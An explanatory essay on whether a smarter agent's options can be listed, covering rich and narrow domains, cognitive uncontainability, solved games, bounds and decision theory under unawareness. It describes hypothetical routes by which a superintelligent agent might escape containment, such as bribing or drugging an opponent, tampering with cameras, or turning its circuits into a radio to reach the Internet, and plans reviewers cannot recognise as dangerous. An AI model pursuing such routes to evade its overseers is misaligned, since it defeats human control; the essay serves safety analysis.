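# Rich and Narrow Domains: When Can a Smarter Agent's Options Be Listed?

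## What makes a domain narrow or rich

In AI safety, a domain is narrow if people can list everything an agent could do in it, or can at least show that certain outcomes are out of the agent's reach. A domain is rich if they can do neither. The distinction matters most when the agent is more capable than the people watching it. A smarter agent can't surprise people who have already listed every move, but in a rich domain it may reach an outcome in a way that none of them had thought of.

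Tic-tac-toe can be a narrow domain or a rich one, depending on whether we consider only its rules or also the people and objects involved. Under the rules, two players take turns marking nine squares. Anyone with patience can work through every line of play and find that two careful players always draw. No machine, however intelligent, can beat a careful opponent, because the rules allow no other moves. When the game is played in a room against a person, things outside the rules can also decide who wins. The person gets tired, has moods, and might take money to lose, and a sleeve can smudge a pencil mark.

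A *domain* is the situation an agent acts in, which consists of the actions open to it and the mechanisms by which those actions have effects. The game on paper and the game in the room are different domains, even though the same marks go on the same grid. An *option* is an action or plan open to an agent in a domain, such as taking the centre square or offering the opponent money. A *route* is a chain of actions and effects that leads from the agent to a given outcome. For example, the agent offers money, the opponent is greedy and deliberately makes a bad move, and the agent wins. A *bound* is a proof or well-supported argument that an outcome cannot occur, whatever the agent does. On paper, for example, no player can make a fourth mark before the opponent has made a third. This follows from the rule about taking turns, so nobody needs to check the possible games.

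A *threat model* is a stated list of the ways a system could cause harm, or people could use it to cause harm. It is complete if it includes every route to the harms it covers. AI developers' safety frameworks rely on such lists. The twelve company policies that the evaluation group METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* all set thresholds at which a specific capability would call for new precautions. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, wants a plausible threat model for every threshold, and mostly sets aside AI that could affect the world "in arbitrary ways" as too speculative. Such a list helps protect only against the threats on it, so it matters a great deal whether the domain is narrow enough for the list to be complete.

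### The two conditions

The idea of a rich domain comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who described it in short articles on the reference website Arbital. He defines a domain as rich, relative to our own intelligence, if its search space is too large and irregular for us to search for all of the best strategies, and if we can't easily use its known mechanics to prove that some event can't occur or some goal can't be achieved.

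A rich domain must meet both conditions, so a domain that fails either one is narrow. Tic-tac-toe on paper fails the first because it is small enough to search. Chemistry fails the second, at least for some outcomes. Nobody could try every mixture at every temperature, but the Arbital article *Strong uncontainability* points out that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. We can rule this out without searching through recipes, because chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms but do not change the nuclei, and a lead nucleus has 82 protons while a gold nucleus has 79. This bound covers only chemical reactions. An agent could still make gold from lead with a particle accelerator, or sell the lead and buy gold.

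The definition includes the words "relative to our own intelligence", so whether a domain is rich depends on who is trying to survey it. A four-year-old who keeps losing at tic-tac-toe cannot search even a game that small, and a civilisation with better physics and psychology might find narrow what people now find rich. The definition does not settle whether the observer's tools count. This is a problem because a domain that is too large for a person to search with a pencil may be easy for the same person to search with a computer.

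Yudkowsky also gives a spectrum from narrow to rich: logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet, the real world. In a logical game, as Yudkowsky explains in *Logical game*, the universe consists only of the board and two disembodied players, and the rules of the game are the laws of physics. Real-world tic-tac-toe is richer than logical go, even though go has vastly more positions than anyone could examine and tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, because the real-world game includes a human opponent in a physical room.

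Yudkowsky says flatly that logical chess is not rich. No human can search all of it, so the second condition must be what makes it narrow, but whether the rules give us an easily seen bound depends on the outcome in question. We can see at a glance from the rules that a pawn will not move backwards and that a player will not fall ill, but not whether White can force a win.

In real-world chess, by contrast, a player's options can't all be listed. Yudkowsky's list of ways to win begins with a move that exploits the opponent's particular psychology. The player could also annoy the opponent, induce a lapse of memory, or offer candy or a promise to lose future games in return for this one. Other entries include drugging or shooting the opponent, switching pieces while nobody is looking, bribing the referees, and tampering with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. In the most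 elaborate entry, the player uses its own circuits as a radio (an experiment with evolved circuits provides a precedent), joins a nearby wireless network, and builds a smarter agent on the Internet. The last entry is a placeholder for any other way to get whatever winning the game was supposed to achieve, so the list has no natural end.

### Agents that fit inside an observer's head

Richness describes domains, while cognitive uncontainability describes agents. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Otherwise, the agent is containable. The term doesn't refer to confinement by locks or firewalls, so a thermostat with an Internet connection is containable, but a brilliant strategist in a cell may not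 be.

When an observer can't predict exactly what an agent will do, the reason is usually that the agent is smarter than the observer. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all.

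*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the chess program Stockfish's moves are hard to predict, but even a weaker player can predict that it will win. Both can be true because knowing the rules of chess is different from knowing what follows from them. The rules fit on a page, but nobody can hold in mind all the games they permit, and the stronger player knows more about those games. This is awkward for someone drawing up a threat model, who has a fair idea of where the agent will end up but no idea how it will get there.

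An agent can be unpredictable without being smarter than humans. An agent that is less competent than humans overall may search a part of the space that humans handle badly, and its strategies there may be hard to predict. Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. If so, uncontainable agents could appear before superintelligence, and quite simple programs can provide some of the evidence about them.

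A strongly uncontainable agent knows facts that the observer lacks, and can use them in strategies that the observer would not recognise as successful even after seeing them. The standard example is an 11th-century householder who wants a cooler house. This person would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. An air conditioner compresses a fluid, which heats it, then releases that heat outdoors and lets the fluid expand and cool indoors. The householder does not know how pressure relates to temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, and so would see only a box with pipes in it. *Strong uncontainability*, which sets the same story in the 10th century, adds that a person who hit on the exact blueprint by luck would still not expect it to cool anything.

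Strong uncontainability is worse than ordinary unpredictability for anyone keeping a threat list, because reviewers may read the agent's plan, see nothing wrong with it, and approve it. If the agent were merely more inventive than its reviewers, they might still be able to stop a bad plan by reading it first.

The air conditioner example shows that a list of ways to cool a house can be incomplete, but it doesn't show that a bound can fail, because the medieval householder had no well-tested law that forbade cooling one. Somebody could also have taught the householder how an air conditioner works. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence would have methods that humans could not follow even with an explanation, as a chimpanzee cannot follow an air conditioner. Yudkowsky returned to the comparison in a 2023 essay for TIME, where "the 11th century trying to fight the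 21st century" stands for humanity against a hostile superhuman AI. Whether the metaphor holds depends a good deal on how many real bounds modern science has that the 11th century lacked.

*Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides of that question. It expects strongly uncontainable agents partly because human psychology is complicated, full of unknown pathways, and has yielded surprising exploits before. It also argues from history that people of the 10th century could not have anticipated people of the 20th, who had the same kind of brain, and that it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the true and final laws of the universe. On the other side, it notes that chemists know their rules precisely, as in the case of lead and gold. A weaker argument on this side comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. If some undiscovered physics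 allowed travel faster than light, their absence would be even harder to explain, so it is slight evidence that no agent, however advanced, can travel that fast.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different domains. An agent could be strongly uncontainable when it deals with people but quite containable when it deals with reagents. The article notes that no agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain, since every agent is containable at formal tic-tac-toe. Similarly, the best chess programs are uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything they might play. But the novice can easily contain them in the wider world, knowing that they will not physically disturb the board.

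The novice is right about that because an ordinary chess program considers only chess moves. If a more general agent ran on the same computer with the same task, the novice would no longer have grounds for confidence. As Yudkowsky remarks, every game and every computer exists within the real world. An agent's domain depends on everything it could act on, which is hard to tell from the name of its task.

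### The one-in-three claim

Yudkowsky argues that almost all real-world problems occupy rich domains, or could for all we know, because most real things are entangled with many other real things. He grants that "almost all" and "could" are imprecise, and offers a more definite claim. If a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more capable than any human, has options more complicated than those of a theorem-proving oracle, he says we should assign at least a 1/3 probability to its being cognitively uncontainable. A theorem-proving oracle is a machine that outputs only proofs of theorems its operators chose beforehand, which a mechanical checker then accepts or rejects.

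The claim is fairly mild for any single system, since someone who accepts it can still think the system is twice as likely to be containable as not. Its force comes from the word "every", because a developer cannot avoid the claim by choosing a modest task. Nearly any useful task gives an agent more options than the oracle has.

The 1/3 is Yudkowsky's stipulated reading of "almost all", and no data or calculation supports it. The Arbital articles are short and partly unfinished. One is labeled "work in progress", and some end in notes for a later draft. In the academic literature, Roman Yampolskiy discusses cognitive uncontainability in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), but he relies heavily on quotations from the articles. The articles don't settle on a figure either. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether, under the best conditions, anyone could reasonably be closer to 20% or 80%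 confident of having contained an AI in a software sandbox with no rich output channel. At 80%, the chance of failure would be 20%, which is below 1/3. If sandbox containment and cognitive containment occur together, a well-sandboxed system would then be an exception to the claim.

The argument from entanglement is also too weak to establish the thesis. Because everything interacts, even a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, which is why Yudkowsky uses logical tic-tac-toe as his example of an indisputably narrow domain. But to make use of the pebble, an agent would have to isolate some effect on the Moon that it could control, and Yudkowsky himself doubts that any AI could. So entanglement gives a reason to think that no physical domain is perfectly closed. How many of the openings an agent could use is an empirical question, and the answer may differ widely between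 a sealed computer and an office full of people.

Yudkowsky advises designers to be conservative about calling a domain narrow and to flag every point where a safety argument relies on the agent having few options. An agent smarter than its designers could look for the smallest loophole in their reasoning about how safe they are. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever says a domain is narrow. To overturn the 1/3 claim, that person would have to name a domain with more in it than the oracle's and justify better than two-to-one confidence that people can foresee the limits of what a superintelligence could do there.

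## Solved games: what a complete list of options proves

Whether people can search a domain depends on their tools as well as their patience. With computers, programmers have searched several board games to the end, so we can see what follows from a complete list of options.

### Counting tic-tac-toe

Two players can fill the nine squares in 9! = 362,880 different orders, but there are fewer finished games because play stops when somebody completes a line. The usual figure is 255,168, as in the title of the web page *255168 ways of playing tic tac toe*, and it can be checked by hand. The shortest games end on the fifth mark. The first player has completed one of eight lines, in any of 3! = 6 orders, and the opponent has marked two of the other six squares in one of 6 × 5 = 30 ways, which makes 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440 games. Each leaves four squares empty, which the players could have filled in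 4! = 24 orders, so each game accounts for 24 of the 362,880 orderings. Counting the longer games in the same way brings the total to 255,168.

| Game ends on mark | Finished games | Orderings per game | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,440 | 24 | 34,560 |
| 6 | 5,328 | 6 | 31,968 |
| 7 | 47,952 | 2 | 95,904 |
| 8 | 72,576 | 1 | 72,576 |
| 9 | 127,872 | 1 | 127,872 |
| Total | 255,168 | | 362,880 |

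Many of these games pass through the same positions. There are only 5,478 legal positions, including the empty board, and 765 if we treat rotations and mirror images as the same. The counts for boards with zero to nine marks are 1, 3, 12, 38, 108, 174, 204, 153, 57 and 15. Even a list this short is easy to get wrong. When Vitaliy Kaurov ran the code from Gustafson's *Visualizing the game graphs of Tic-Tac-Toe-like games*, it gave 63 positions after three marks instead of 38.

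### Working backwards from the end

Backward induction finds the result of every position by starting from finished games. Suppose it is X's turn here, with the squares numbered 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom:

```
X O O
. X .
. X O
```

Squares 4, 6 and 7 are empty, and O is threatening to complete the right-hand column at 6. If X plays 4 or 7, O plays 6 and wins. If X plays 6, O can reply at 7 or 4. A reply at 7 lets X win by completing the middle row at 4. A reply at 4 leaves X only square 7, which completes no line, so the game is drawn. O will prefer the draw, and since X's other moves lose, the position is a draw.

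A program can do the same for every position with three empty squares, then use those results for positions with four, and so on back to the empty board, which is also a draw. Böck (2025) gives the general rule in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. If no move does that but some move leads to a draw, the position is a draw. Otherwise it is a loss.

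This procedure does not depend on how the opponent chooses a move, because it covers every legal one. A player who follows the results therefore cannot lose, even to a superintelligence. A smarter player might still do better against people who make mistakes, since it could steer them into positions where mistakes are likely.

### How far the search has reached

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved the game in 1988 by working out winning strategies rather than listing positions. Böck did list them, in an 89.6-gigabyte table that gives the result of every position. Nobody could memorize the table, but anyone with a laptop and a large enough disk can use it to look up what a player can force.

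For larger games, we need a less ambitious goal. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. A game is strongly solved if we know the result of every position that can arise, weakly solved if we know the result from the start and a strategy that achieves it, and ultra-weakly solved if we know only the result from the start.

Checkers is weakly solved. Researchers worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play reached those positions. The forward search covered only about 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions. This was enough because a proof that Black can draw needs only one good move at each of Black's turns, although it must answer every move White might make. Because the proof leaves out so many positions,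 it may not show one side how to win after the other makes a losing mistake.

Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, saved work in the same way on a game with far more positions. From nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares, Takizawa picked 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw. A computer cluster then confirmed every prediction by solving about 1.5 billion positions from later in the game. Takizawa considers a strong solution of Othello intractable. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) defines a compromise, a solution that covers the positions that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly, and achieves it for 6 × 6 Othello.

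A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, and complete tables exist only for endings with up to seven, including the kings. In February 2026 the chess website Lichess, in *Op1*, released a table for some of the eight-piece endings. It takes up 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3% of the legal eight-piece positions. Lichess says the full set is "not on the horizon".

Go is even further from being solved. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solve boards of up to 30 points and find that the work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added. They estimate that a 6 × 6 board would take about 50 days on one of their machines. If that trend held from 30 points to the 361 of a full board, the work would grow by a factor of at least 10^110.

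| Game | Positions | Computation | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, 7 × 6 | about 4.5 × 10^12 | all positions, in 47 hours on one processor core | first player wins | Böck |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | about 10^14 positions searched forwards, between 1989 and 2007 | draw | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Othello, 8 × 8 | about 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 positions | draw | Takizawa |
| Chess, seven pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 | all positions | known for each position | Lichess |
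| Chess, eight pieces | 3.8 × 10^16 | 5.0 × 10^14 positions | known for 1.3% | Lichess |
| Chess, whole game | 10^40 to 10^50 | no complete search | unknown | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Go, 5 × 6 | at most 2 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^12 search steps | Black wins by 4 points | Kharma and Schintke |
| Go, 19 × 19 | 2.1 × 10^170, as John Tromp found in 2016 | no complete search | unknown | |

### Bounds without a list

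People can know the best result of a game without searching it. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. The first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. Hex cannot end in a draw, so the first player must have a winning strategy.

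We can also bound what an opponent can achieve without examining any games. Take tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board, where a player needs all five squares of a line. There are 25! orders for filling the board, or about 1.6 × 10^25. But we can divide every square except the centre into pairs, marked here by letters:

```
K A H A L
F B B I J
C G . I C
F G D D J
L E H E K
```

Each of the twelve lines contains both squares of some pair. The top row has both A's, for example, and one of the diagonals has both K's. Whenever the opponent takes a square, the defender takes its partner, or any free square if the partner is already taken or the opponent took the centre. The opponent therefore never gets both squares of a pair and can't complete a line. This works against any opponent, and the defender only has to remember twelve pairs.

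In chess, a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach a dark one, because every diagonal step keeps it on the same colour. No player can ever have ten queens, because each side starts with one queen and eight pawns that could become queens. Both facts hold in all of the 10^40 or more positions. The eight-piece table also relies on a bound of this kind. It contains only endings in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can reach the far end without a capture, so Lichess could solve these endings without first solving most of the others.

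Chess therefore meets only one of the two conditions for a rich domain, and Go on a 4 × 7 board meets only the other. Nobody can win by more than 28 points on that board, because it has only 28, but it is not obvious from the rules that Black's best result is 12. Kharma and Schintke needed about 82 billion search steps to establish that, which took their machine less than an hour.

In threat modeling, a bound is often more useful than a list of options, but bounds cover only the outcomes that someone thought to ask about.

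### Rules that can run any program

For some games, no general method can tell us how they will end, even though we know all the rules. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) prove this for a trading card game with more than 20,000 cards in *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete*. They construct a legal position that works as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

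Creature tokens on the table serve as the computer's memory. Each of the machine's 18 symbols has its own type of creature, and a token's strength records its distance from the place where the machine is reading. On each cycle, the cards force one player, Alice, to cast a spell that kills the token at that place. Another card, whose text the players altered earlier in the game, then creates the token for the symbol the machine should write. Further spells strengthen or weaken the other tokens, which moves the machine one step along its memory. Alice wins if the program stops, and the game is a draw if it runs forever.

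To predict the winner of every such position, we would therefore need to solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, we could use it to build a second program that predicts whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite.

Neither player has any choices in the Magic construction. Each turn's list of options is complete and has one entry, yet there is no general way to work out where the moves lead. Few games are like this, though *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) adds another card game. Chess and checkers have finite boards, so a long enough search would finish. The Magic construction needs unlimited memory, and a real table runs out of room for tokens.

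### Does undecidability make AI uncontainable?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting problem to AI. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm humans. For any program T, one could build a new program that runs T in isolation and, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The paper also assumes that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and concludes that nobody can compute whether to let it run.

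The theorem is correct, but much weaker than the title suggests. It rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A developer needs the right answer for only one program, and can design that program to be easy to check. For example, a program that prints one word and stops is harmless whether or not a universal checker exists. The paper also requires the control system to let a program run if and only if it is harmless. A more cautious system could block every program it failed to prove harmless. No theorem rules out such a system, although it would also block some harmless programs.

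The proof requires T to do no harm while it runs, and the paper's reason for assuming this is that a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. That assumption bounds what T can do, even though T can be any program. Being able to run every program therefore does not by itself make a system impossible to bound.

One of the paper's examples has since turned out to support this reply. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of internal states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote the paper, the five-state case was still open because about 40 machines were believed to run forever but no one had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, even though no general method can identify busy beavers for every number of states.

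Real computers have finite memory, so a long enough search could settle whether any program on them stops. This is a weaker reply because the search would be impractical. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far more than there are positions in Go.

The paper acknowledges that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argues that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in that way. This may well be true, and it is the part of the argument that matters most for rich domains. But it depends on how much useful work a restricted system can do, which computability theory can't settle.

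### The rules and the room

Every proof about a game depends on its exact rules. An earlier computation had found that Black could capture the whole of a 4 × 7 Go board and win by 28 points. Kharma and Schintke found that Black wins by 12. Both results are correct under their own rules. In the older rules, a pass could lift the ban on an immediate recapture, which let Black capture a large white group at the end. Kharma and Schintke's rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier board, so that recapture stays illegal, both players pass, and the group survives.

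The proofs also rely on computers that can fail. Takizawa concedes that memory or processor faults may have occurred, though they are very unlikely to have changed the final result. Kharma and Schintke cite reports that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines give wrong answers without warning. They guard against such faults, and against bugs, by running the proof again.

Even a flawless proof covers only moves on the board. Some programs have won by crashing their opponent's computer, but such a win would not contradict the checkers result. The 1994 world championship match between Marion Tinsley and Chinook, the checkers program from the same project, didn't contradict it either. Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, fell ill and withdrew partway through.

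## Arguments about whether possibilities can be listed at all

The rules of a board game define the legal moves, so a program can start searching immediately. Most situations have no such rules, so somebody has to list what might happen before anyone can search the possibilities. Economists, philosophers and biologists disagree about when people can make such a list.

### Small worlds and large worlds

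The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In this theory, a person lists the possible states of the world, the available acts, and the consequence of each act in each state. Savage proved that if the person's preferences among acts meet certain consistency conditions, they behave as though they had assigned a probability to every state and a numerical value to every consequence, and always chose the act with the highest expected value. When evidence arrives, they apply Bayes' rule by discarding the states it rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they again add up to 1.

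Savage meant the theory only for what he called small worlds. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the term with two proverbs that Savage used. People in a small world can always look before they leap, while people in a large world can't cross some bridges until they come to them. In *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) put a manufacturer who wants to package 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible in a small world, because solid geometry determines the best can. They put a manufacturer designing a flight control system in a large world, because the conditions the aircraft will meet are complex and uncertain.

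Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that many economists are wrong to treat Savage's theory as the rational way to make any decision. Savage's axioms require people's bets to be consistent, but not accurate. A roulette player who feels lucky can bet consistently and still be wrong about the wheel. On Binmore's reading, accuracy has to come from work people do before applying the theory. They imagine every way events might go, ask what they would believe in each case, and adjust those beliefs until they fit together. Bayes' rule then merely saves them from remembering the results. But nobody can do this work for events they haven't imagined. Newton, for example, could not have been expected to consider that speeds near the speed of light don't simply add up.

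Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition. Savage was stricter, and remarked that nobody could play even chess by considering every possibility before acting. They disagree about whether a list of possibilities only has to exist or whether somebody must also be able to examine it.

A small world is not quite the same as a narrow domain, because Savage's distinction doesn't account for limits on what is possible. Chemistry is a large world in Savage's terms, but a narrow domain for the goal of turning lead into gold.

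### Gaps in the list

Someone about to toss an untested coin knows it will land heads or tails, but may only be willing to say that the chance of heads is between 45% and 55%. Someone listing what could go wrong with a computer has a different problem if they have never heard of computer viruses, because their list will be incomplete. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, point out that many theories of deep uncertainty deal only with problems like the coin. These theories replace a single probability with a range, or with some other measure, but assume that the list of states is complete.

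Economists call the other problem unawareness. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argued in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) that the usual models cannot represent it. These models treat a proposition as the set of states in which it is true. Suppose that Ann is unaware of computer viruses, and so of the proposition that her computer has one. The argument assumes four things about her:

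- If Ann is unaware of a proposition, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- If she is unaware of a proposition, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it.
- She never knows, of any particular proposition, that she is unaware of it.
- She knows everything that is true in every state.

Let U stand for "Ann is unaware of the virus proposition". People are unaware of their own unawareness, so Ann is unaware of U and therefore doesn't know that she doesn't know U. But "Ann doesn't know U" is true in every state, so she does know that she doesn't know U. This contradiction means Ann can't be unaware of anything.

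In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2016) accept the proof but not its conclusion. The proof requires the assumptions to hold in every state of the model, including states included only to represent what Ann considers possible. They construct a three-state model in which the assumptions hold in the real situation and Ann is still unaware of something.

They then prove their own impossibility result. Suppose that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q, and that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p. In a state-space model, p is the same proposition as "p and (q or not q)", because both are true in exactly the same states. So if Ann is aware of p, she is aware of "q or not q". This is the negation of "q and not q", so she is also aware of "q and not q", and therefore of q, whatever q is.

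How much this matters depends on what "unaware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish failing to attend to something, lacking the concepts for it, and being unable to process it, and argue that standard models may work for two of the three. In their example of inattention, from Sherlock Holmes, a police inspector has not thought about the fact that a dog did nothing in the night, but he understands at once when Holmes mentions it. Reviewers can fix such gaps in a threat model with a checklist or a second reader. A checklist would not have helped the medieval householder think of an air conditioner, because the householder lacked the concepts to understand the entry.

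### Making room for the unknown

Anyone can make a list complete by adding "something I have not thought of", as Yudkowsky did at the end of his list of ways to win at real-world chess. The entry covers everything missing from the list but suggests no precautions. To use it in Savage's theory, a person would also have to say how likely it is and what would follow from it.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for what to do when a new possibility turns up. They call it reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are possibilities that a person already knew about, P is the old probability and P′ the new one, then

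P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a shopkeeper knows of three reasons why stock goes missing, and then learns that the stock-counting software might be faulty. The new possibility takes some share of the total probability, and the probabilities of the three old ones fall by the same proportion.

| Cause | Before | If the new cause gets 20% | If the new cause gets 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 50% | 40% | 20% |
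| Staff theft | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| Delivery errors | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| Faulty software | not listed | 20% | 60% |

The old causes stay in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2 in both columns, so both satisfy the rule. If the new cause gets a share d, the shopkeeper multiplies each old probability by 1 − d. But the rule doesn't determine d, which is what the shopkeeper most needs to know.

A similar gap appears when an old entry turns out to contain two possibilities. In an example from Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021), a patient thinks that disease A has probability 1/2 and diseases B and C have 1/4 each. A doctor explains that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests have ruled out C2. If the patient divides C's probability equally between the variants, ruling out C2 removes 1/8, and the probabilities of A, B and C1 become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the patient instead gives C1 three quarters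 of C's probability, the results are 8/15, 4/15 and 3/15. A remains twice as likely as B either way, and Piermont's rule allows both answers.

Binmore suggests giving a new possibility a range instead of a single number. The bottom of the range is the probability of the largest old event that lies wholly inside the new one, and the top is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. Before the test results, C2 would have a range from 0 to 1/4, because it is part of C. But a new possibility that overlaps every old entry without containing any of them has a range from 0 to 1, which gives the patient no information.

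The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that even the ratio rule is not a general requirement of rationality. For instance, the shopkeeper might discover that employees can edit the stock records. Since this makes staff theft easier to hide, the shopkeeper should now consider it more likely relative to shoplifting.

If people have kept a record of past surprises, they can use it to estimate the chance of another. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a formula that statisticians developed for the discovery of new species. After T observations of K different kinds, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

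(αK + θ) / (T + θ)

Here θ reflects how much novelty a person expects at the start, and α reflects how much each new kind they see raises that expectation. Suppose a company has recorded 100 incidents of 12 kinds. If α = 0 and θ = 1, which gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 1/101, or about 1%. If α = 0.5 and θ is still 1, the chance is 7/101, or about 7%. Schipper shows how to work out a person's α and θ from the bets they will accept, but these values describe only what the person believes, which may be inaccurate.

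The formula also assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. This is reasonable if the same process produces all of them, but not if the company replaces its software with a more capable agent after the hundredth incident. The old record would be even more misleading if the new agent looked for routes its overseers had not listed.

### The screwdriver argument

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) that for some things no procedure could produce a complete list. His example is the uses of a screwdriver. People can use one to drive a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or stab an assailant. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, and rent the spear to local people for 5% of the catch. Kauffman says that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike the whole numbers, have no natural order. He concludes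 that no algorithm can list them all.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, apply the argument to evolution. A physicist can list every possible combination of positions and momenta for seven billiard balls before they move, but biologists can't list the possibilities for evolution in advance, because body parts keep acquiring new uses. The swim bladders of fish, for example, evolved from lungs. Longo and colleagues conclude that no law of motion could predict how life will evolve.

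The conclusion about listing doesn't follow from the two premises. Ordering fractions by size doesn't help us list them, since there is always another fraction between any two. We can still list all the positive ones by taking those whose numerator and denominator add up to 2, then 3, then 4, and so on, because only finitely many fractions share each total. Descriptions of uses are even easier to list. With 26 letters and a space, a program can print every text of one character, then every text of two characters, and so on. "Stab an assailant" has 17 characters, so it will appear among the first 2.2 × 10^24 texts. Every use that somebody can describe in a finite number of words will appear eventually.

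Almost all of the texts will be gibberish, and many of the others will describe things that don't work. The difficulty is recognising the ones that describe things that do. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) shows how hard this can be even when the laws and the vocabulary are fixed. It constructs a system in which description number n becomes relevant exactly when computation number n stops. Running the system for long enough will confirm each relevant description. But no algorithm can decide which descriptions will never become relevant, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. A program could therefore list every description that ever becomes relevant, but in general nobody could tell when the list was complete.

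*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* also describes a different system, in which the descriptions become relevant in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, so anyone can state the whole list at the start. Whether people can know that their list is complete depends on how the particular system behaves, and Kauffman's two premises don't settle that.

Kauffman and Roli (2024) make a better argument about language, which is that people can't deduce new uses of an object from its old ones. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and its sharp corners can crack a coconut. Someone who knew only that an object was a paperweight couldn't deduce that it cracks coconuts, because it might be a banana peel. Someone who also knew that it was hard and had corners could work this out, but to prepare a complete description, they would need to know in advance which properties would matter.

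The best reply to the example of the program that prints every text is that a list of sentences is a list of possibilities only for people who have the concepts in them, and new inventions bring new concepts. In the 11th century, the program's output would have included "use the blade to connect the battery terminals", but no reader could have understood it. The artificial-life researcher Tim Taylor similarly treats novelty as a gap in the observer's model.

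Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, notes that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite set, and that our physics depends on this mathematics. The paper asks whether we use this form only because human language has it. If so, parts of reality may have no description we could write, and a list of every possible text would leave them out. This could be true, but nobody can give an example of such a part of reality, because that would require describing it.

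Kauffman argues that we can't avoid the problem by describing every use as a movement of atoms in a fixed vocabulary, because "use" is not a term in physics. A heart pumps blood and also makes sounds, but only pumping counts as its function, because it keeps the animal alive. A list of atomic movements would include every use, but we could not tell from it which movements were uses.

That is a good reply in biology, but people concerned with harm can often recognize it without identifying the use that caused it. They can tell that a house has burned down without knowing what started the fire. Bounds also apply to uses that nobody has described. For example, no use of a screwdriver will get more energy out of it than goes in.

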